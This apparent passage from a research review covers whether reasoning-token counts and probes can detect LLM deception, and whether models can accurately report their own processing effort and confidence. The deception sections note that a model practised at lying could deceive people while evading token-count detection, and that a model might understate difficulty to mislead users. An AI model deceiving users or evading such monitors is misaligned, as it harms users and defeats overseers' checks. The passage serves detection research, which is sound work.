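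The main alternative to token count is a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations to separate honest examples from deceptive ones. A probe can use any pattern in the activations, including patterns that reflect whether a statement is true and are unrelated to effort. Token count is only a single number, so a probe with good training examples should usually do better on similar cases.

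Token count is much easier to obtain than a probe's output, because a probe needs access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outsiders. OpenAI's programming interface reports the exact number of reasoning tokens, though not the reasoning itself. Response time can substitute for token count. The two had a rank correlation of .78 for GPT-OSS over the internet, and above .97 for the two models the researchers ran on their own computers. Token count also requires less training data than a probe, but someone still has to decide how many tokens are suspicious.

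Trustworthy examples of deception are hard to find for both probes and token counts, and a high score on a test set can be misleading. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) demonstrated this with text written by people. Participants argued for statements they did or didn't believe, so a deceptive argument could be factually correct. Several classifiers that did well on earlier collections of lies performed near chance on this one, probably because they had learned quirks of how researchers gathered the earlier examples. Similarly, a probe trained on role play could learn to detect role play rather than lying, and a token-count threshold could detect unusual instructions.

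### Separating lying from difficulty

A better experiment would use questions with only two possible answers, so that a liar has no more choice than a truth-teller. It would include both easy and hard questions, and measure difficulty by the model's error rate and token count when it answers truthfully.

The most important control is an honest task that requires the same steps as a lie. If a user asks which of two options is false, the model has to work out the truth and then give the other option, but it doesn't mislead anyone. Giving the model a strange role in which it tells the truth would show how many tokens it uses just to understand an unfamiliar role. The token counts below are invented to illustrate what two explanations would predict.

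| Task | If the steps and the role explain the cost | If misleading someone adds a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Give the true option | 200 | 200 |
| Give the true option in a strange role | 260 | 260 |
| Give the false option because the user asked for it | 300 | 300 |
| Give the false option in the role of a liar | 360 | 500 |

In the first column of results, the role adds 60 tokens and finding the false option adds 100, and the lie adds 160, exactly the sum of the two. In the second column, the lie adds 140 tokens more than its parts combined. Only those extra 140 tokens would be evidence that lying itself takes effort, though an objection to the instruction could still account for some of them.

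To address that objection, the researchers could also give the model a reason to mislead the user without telling it to. They would count a false answer as a likely lie only if the model reliably gave the true answer once they removed the reason. This follows the advice of Smith and colleagues to compare closely related situations before drawing conclusions about a model's beliefs and goals. The researchers could then set a threshold for flagging lies using only truthful answers to easy and hard questions, and test it on lies about new questions.

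The final step would be to train a copy of the model on some of the false answers until it gave them as readily as true ones, then check that it still answered truthfully when nobody had anything to gain from a lie. If the copy's lies took no extra tokens, the original model's lies would have taken more because they were unpractised, and a model with enough practice could deceive people without being detected by this method.

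## Self-modelling: can a model report its own processing effort?

When asked how hard a question was, a chatbot will usually answer. It might be self-modelling, which means having and using information about its own internal states, or it might just be producing a plausible reply. Most statements that models make about themselves are hard to check. If a model claims to be curious, for example, nobody knows what to measure. Reports of effort are easier to check, because researchers can record the model's entropy, its surprisal or the number of reasoning tokens it wrote, and see whether the reports rise and fall with them. A match would show that the reports track the recorded signal, but the signal might still not be a valid measure of effort.

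### Where a correct report can come from

Suppose a model writes 9,000 reasoning tokens on a competition geometry problem and then rates the problem as hard. It may have inferred the difficulty from the problem's text, as any reader could. It may have used general knowledge about language models, such as which kinds of problem they tend to get wrong. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) similarly notes that a model can correctly call itself a transformer because its training included that fact. Or the rating may depend on what happened inside the model while it worked on the problem. Philosophers call this privileged access, meaning access to one's own states that an outside observer lacks.

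A model can seem to have privileged access to facts about itself when it is only inferring them from text. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model wrote a sentence and then correctly identified its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses among likely tokens. Later work found that the model's answer followed the style of the sentence, not the actual setting. A different model that read the same sentence did just as well.

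As the standard control, researchers give a second model the same text and check whether it predicts the first model's signal as well as the first model does. They should also run the comparison in reverse, because one model may be a better judge of difficulty. The invented correlations below are between two models' difficulty ratings and the number of reasoning tokens each model wrote.

| Explanation | Ratings by | Correlation with A's tokens | Correlation with B's tokens |
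|---|---|---|---|
| A is the better judge | A | .60 | .60 |
| A is the better judge | B | .45 | .45 |
| Both have privileged access | A | .60 | .45 |
| Both have privileged access | B | .45 | .60 |

Even the pattern in the last two rows isn't conclusive. A model trained on a lot of chemistry may write little when solving chemistry problems and also rate them as easy, without any access to its own states. The control is therefore most convincing when the two models are nearly identical.

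### Asking about probabilities

A model's probabilities are the easiest internal quantity to check. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared two ways of obtaining them. For example, one can measure the probability of "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", or quote the phrase and ask the model which word is most likely to come next. If a model reported its probabilities perfectly, both methods would give the same result.

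"Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models" compared models' answers to prompts with the probabilities measured directly from the models. It tested six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families on predicting words, choosing plausible endings and judging grammar. The answers did not match the measured probabilities, and the mismatch generally grew as the task became less like continuing a sentence. The probabilities were usually at least as accurate as the answers. A model can therefore have learned a rule of grammar and still answer a question about it wrongly.

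Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated this comparison on 21 newer models and added the control for privileged access. Some of the models were copies of OLMo 2 that differed only in their random starting points. In the main experiment, each model saw pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. Its measured preference was

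log *P*(sentence 1) − log *P*(sentence 2)

which is how much more surprising the second sentence was to the model than the first. The researchers then asked which sentence was better English, using eight different prompts, and correlated each model's stated preferences with the measured preferences of every model, including its own.

Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly with each other. Cohen's kappa was about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. One model's stated preferences predicted another's measured preferences better when the two models were more alike. But a model's stated preferences predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a near-copy. A second experiment, on word prediction, also found no sign of privileged access.

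This is the most carefully controlled evidence on whether models can report their own surprisal, and it is negative. However, the questions were about English rather than the model, so a model could answer them from what it has learned about grammar, even if it were able to use its own probabilities. Asking the model which sentence it had found less predictable would test self-report more directly.

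### Training a model to predict itself

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had earlier reported a more encouraging result in *Looking Inward*. They trained models to predict features of the answers they would give to hypothetical prompts, such as an answer's second character. A model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model that had been trained on records of that behaviour. Song and colleagues object that the two models were not near-copies, so they may have differed in other ways.

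Binder and colleagues also suggest a mechanism that involves no monitoring. When asked for the second character of its answer, the model may work out the answer within the forward pass and then extract that character. This self-simulation would use information that an outsider lacks, but it wouldn't measure how hard the answer was to produce. It would also explain why the models failed to predict features of long responses, which they probably can't simulate in one pass. Reasoning length is such a feature, since a model can't work through 5,000 tokens of reasoning in a single pass to count them.

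Later results conflict. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how they would respond to altered prompts. Each model also learned to predict the other's responses as accurately as the other predicted its own. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), models from five families had no consistent advantage in predicting whether their own answers were correct. By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models have privileged access to their own tendencies, and links this ability to more diffuse attention. Attention can become diffuse for many reasons, so that link is weak evidence about the mechanism. The positive results may also depend on the task, since short, easily simulated answers favour self-prediction.

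### Reports about activations

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) asks models about their activations directly. It adapts neurofeedback, in which people watch a reading of their own physiological signals and learn to control it. The researchers chose a direction in the model's activations and labelled sentences by whether they scored high or low along it. After seeing labelled examples, the model could predict the labels of new sentences and shift its activations on request. This worked for only a small set of directions, so the researchers concluded that models can monitor only part of what happens inside them.

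Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that the models were monitoring anything. They trained a simple classifier on the input embeddings, the vectors that enter a model's first layer. It predicted labels based on the main direction of variation in the activations at least as well as the model did, so those labels were predictable from the words alone. When the researchers instead based the labels on an arbitrary direction unrelated to the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common label. This second result is weaker evidence against monitoring, because Ji-An and colleagues had already found that models can't report most directions.

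A researcher can rule out inference from the text by changing the model's activations while keeping the text the same. Lindsey added a pattern representing a concept, such as writing in capital letters, to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked them whether they noticed anything unusual. In some trials, the models detected the change and named the concept. Another model reading the same prompt would have had no way to tell that the activations had been changed or which concept had been added.

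Singh and colleagues accept that this test requires privileged access, but argue that the models may only be detecting that something is odd. In an extra condition, they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported this as tampering with their activations. Even when the researchers offered a separate answer for each kind of interference, the models couldn't reliably tell them apart. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) similarly found that large open models can detect an inserted concept without being able to identify it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

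A model that can detect that something is odd without identifying what it is could still use this to report effort, because "that was hard" describes only an amount. But an easy question in strange wording is also odd, so a model that relied on oddness would overestimate its effort on that question.

The strongest evidence would come from identifying the parts of the network that produce the report. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) altered hidden states while keeping the visible text fixed, and found components that affect whether the model reports an alteration and where it says the alteration occurred. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) proposes checking whether a decision and the model's report about it share the same computation. If a model's decision to keep reasoning and its effort rating shared a computation, changing the components that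 make it reason for longer should also change the rating.

### Self-rated effort

*Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of effort ratings. Twelve models answered questions from 38 tasks and then rated their effort, confidence, ability and four other qualities from 1 to 10. The prompt didn't define effort. Higher effort ratings went with more errors, and effort generally predicted failure better than confidence did. For one GPT model, the correlation between a task's average effort rating and the model's accuracy was −.66 on standard tasks and −.93 on hard ones.

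These ratings are useful, but several results suggest that they reflect the task more than the model's processing. The 12 models ranked the tasks by effort in almost the same order. Kendall's *W*, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was .83 on standard tasks and .81 on hard ones, compared with less than .6 for confidence. With agreement this close, one model's ratings could largely replace another's. The ratings also correlated only weakly with response length (.14 on standard tasks and .10 on hard ones), less than with prompt length.

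Bhattacharyya and colleagues give two reasons to think the ratings contain something specific to the model. First, larger models reported less effort on the same tasks (size and effort correlated at −.45 on standard tasks and −.25 on hard ones). This could be because the tasks were easier for them, or because they had learned to describe themselves as more capable. Second, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7, which was not one of the 12 models, rate the difficulty of each question. On standard tasks, the models' own effort ratings still helped predict failure after controlling for these difficulty ratings. On hard tasks, they did so in only six of the 12 models once the controls included difficulty for people.

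The control with Opus was too easy to beat, because Opus rated the question without seeing an answer, while each model rated its effort after producing one. A confused answer is a sign of difficulty that Opus didn't have. Giving Opus the answers as well would show whether the models' ratings contain information that an outsider can't see.

Token counts offer a stricter test because the right answer is a number. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked eight coding agents to estimate how many tokens they would use on 500 software problems, and let them look through the code first. The best correlation between estimated and actual use was .39, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's output tokens, and all eight models guessed too low. Some error is unavoidable because the most expensive of four runs on a problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest.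 The study also didn't have a second model estimate each agent's token use, so even this modest success could come from reading the code rather than from self-knowledge.

An outsider can predict reasoning length fairly well. In *Scout Before You Route*, Milios and Pal (2026) ran each problem through a 4-billion-parameter model without generating any text, then trained linear predictors on its activations to estimate how many tokens larger reasoning models would write. On a set of programming-contest problems, one of the two datasets where the method saved least, the predictors explained 35 to 52 percent of the variance in length. The lengths of the other models' answers explained 67 to 88 percent. A model's estimate of its own reasoning length therefore has to be very good before it counts as evidence of privileged access. The results don't show that outsiders predict better, because these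 predictors had training that Bai and colleagues' agents lacked, and the tasks differed.

Models can also fail to report effort that is visible in their own output. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-R1 can't judge the length of its own reasoning, even though it wrote that reasoning out as text. So part of the difficulty is turning available information into a report.

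A better experiment would use many runs of one model on the same problem. Reasoning length varies a lot between such runs, and general knowledge about the problem's difficulty can't explain a correct report of which runs took more work. Researchers would then show the complete text of each run to a near-copy of the model and ask it which runs took more work. If the original model still answered more accurately, it would have to be using something that isn't in the text.

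### Confidence and the effect of asking

Of the quantities that researchers have compared with entropy, a model's stated confidence is the closest to effort. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that state nearly maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether or not they are right. The entropy of their output separates right answers from wrong ones much better, so it contains useful information about uncertainty that the models don't report.

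A model's stated confidence has some basis in its internal states. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model forms a representation of confidence while answering, before anyone asks for a rating, and later retrieves it. This representation also contains information that the token probabilities lack. But other influences can distort the rating. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models gave some wrong answers almost no confidence when the user supplied them, but up to 60 percent when the same answers appeared as their own.

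Asking a model about its state can also change that state. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate their wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity during conversations, and compared the ratings with probes of the models' hidden states. Where ratings and probe readings were related, the probe explained 2.0 percent of the variance in ratings when the researchers took the reading before the question, and 13.6 percent when they took it after. The question shifted the probe's reading by about three standard deviations, and so did a neutral question about the length of the last response.

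They did not study effort, but the same problem could arise there. A researcher can record entropy or count tokens before asking the model to rate its effort, and those figures won't change afterwards. But the question might change the state that the model draws on for its rating, which could explain a poor match between the rating and the figures.

### Encoded, used and reported

Information about difficulty can be present in a model's hidden states without affecting what the model does or says. To find out whether it is present, researchers train a linear probe:

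estimated difficulty = *w* · *h* + *b*

Here *h* is the model's hidden state after reading a problem, and *w* and *b* are learned from problems of known difficulty. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found a direction in the hidden states that matches human difficulty labels, and *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) looked for such directions across several model families. Probes can also predict the model's own signals. In *Is Discrete Difficulty Sufficient?* (2026), a probe predicted higher entropy for mathematics problems at higher difficulty levels. In *Steering LLM Thinking with Budget Guidance* (2025), a predictor applied to the first reasoning token gave longer estimates of reasoning length for harder problems.

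A probe's findings depend on its training labels. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) distinguishes how hard a problem is for people from how often the model solves it, and the two can differ. A successful probe also does not show that a model encodes anything special about itself. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), probes predicted a model's mathematical errors as well from another model's hidden states as from its own. On factual questions, a model's own states gave at most a small advantage, but a larger one may be hidden because models often get the same questions right and wrong.

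Researchers have to intervene to show that a model uses the information. They could push the hidden state towards "difficult" and see whether the model reasons for longer or declines to answer. Martorell and Bianchi did something similar with their four states, and the ratings moved in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) argues that confidence affects what models do as well as what they report.

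A model can also report difficulty without acting on it. Bhattacharyya and colleagues let models skip hard questions, and asked some of them to consider the required effort first. Claude 4.5 Sonnet correctly answered 39 percent of the questions it attempted when it considered effort first, and 32 percent when it didn't. Gemini 3.0 Flash gave more informative ratings when it considered effort, but it rarely skipped the questions it was going to get wrong, and its accuracy stayed at about 53 percent. A model could also do the reverse, reasoning for longer on hard problems but describing them as easy, either because it can't report the difficulty or because it is misleading the user.

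### Human reports and the question of experience

People, too, partly infer what they report about their own thinking. Singh and colleagues cite classic experiments in which people confidently gave wrong explanations of their own behaviour, and others in which people judged how well they had memorised something by how familiar it seemed. Someone who calls a puzzle hard may likewise be judging by how long it took, which an observer could also have measured. Martorell and Bianchi add that people's answers depend on the wording of the question, and that reporting an emotion can change it.

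A model's reports of effort aren't worse than a person's just because the model infers them. But only the person can draw on a feeling of familiarity, and the evidence that models use comparable cues for effort is still thin. Researchers can examine a model's computations in full, which they can't do with a brain, so they can reasonably ask for more evidence than reports that match measured effort.

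An accurate report of effort would not show that the model experiences effort. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) notes that assessments of whether models have welfare rely mainly on self-reports, although these are unreliable and can be accurate without depending on the state they describe. Even a report that does depend on the right state could come from a simple mechanism. Singh and colleagues imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation norm passes a threshold. A similar rule could count hidden reasoning tokens and print "that was hard" above 5,000. Its reports would be accurate and based on information the user can't see, but nobody would take them as evidence that the program felt strain. Inaccurate reports wouldn't show that a model lacks experiences either, since people have experiences and still misdescribe their own thinking.
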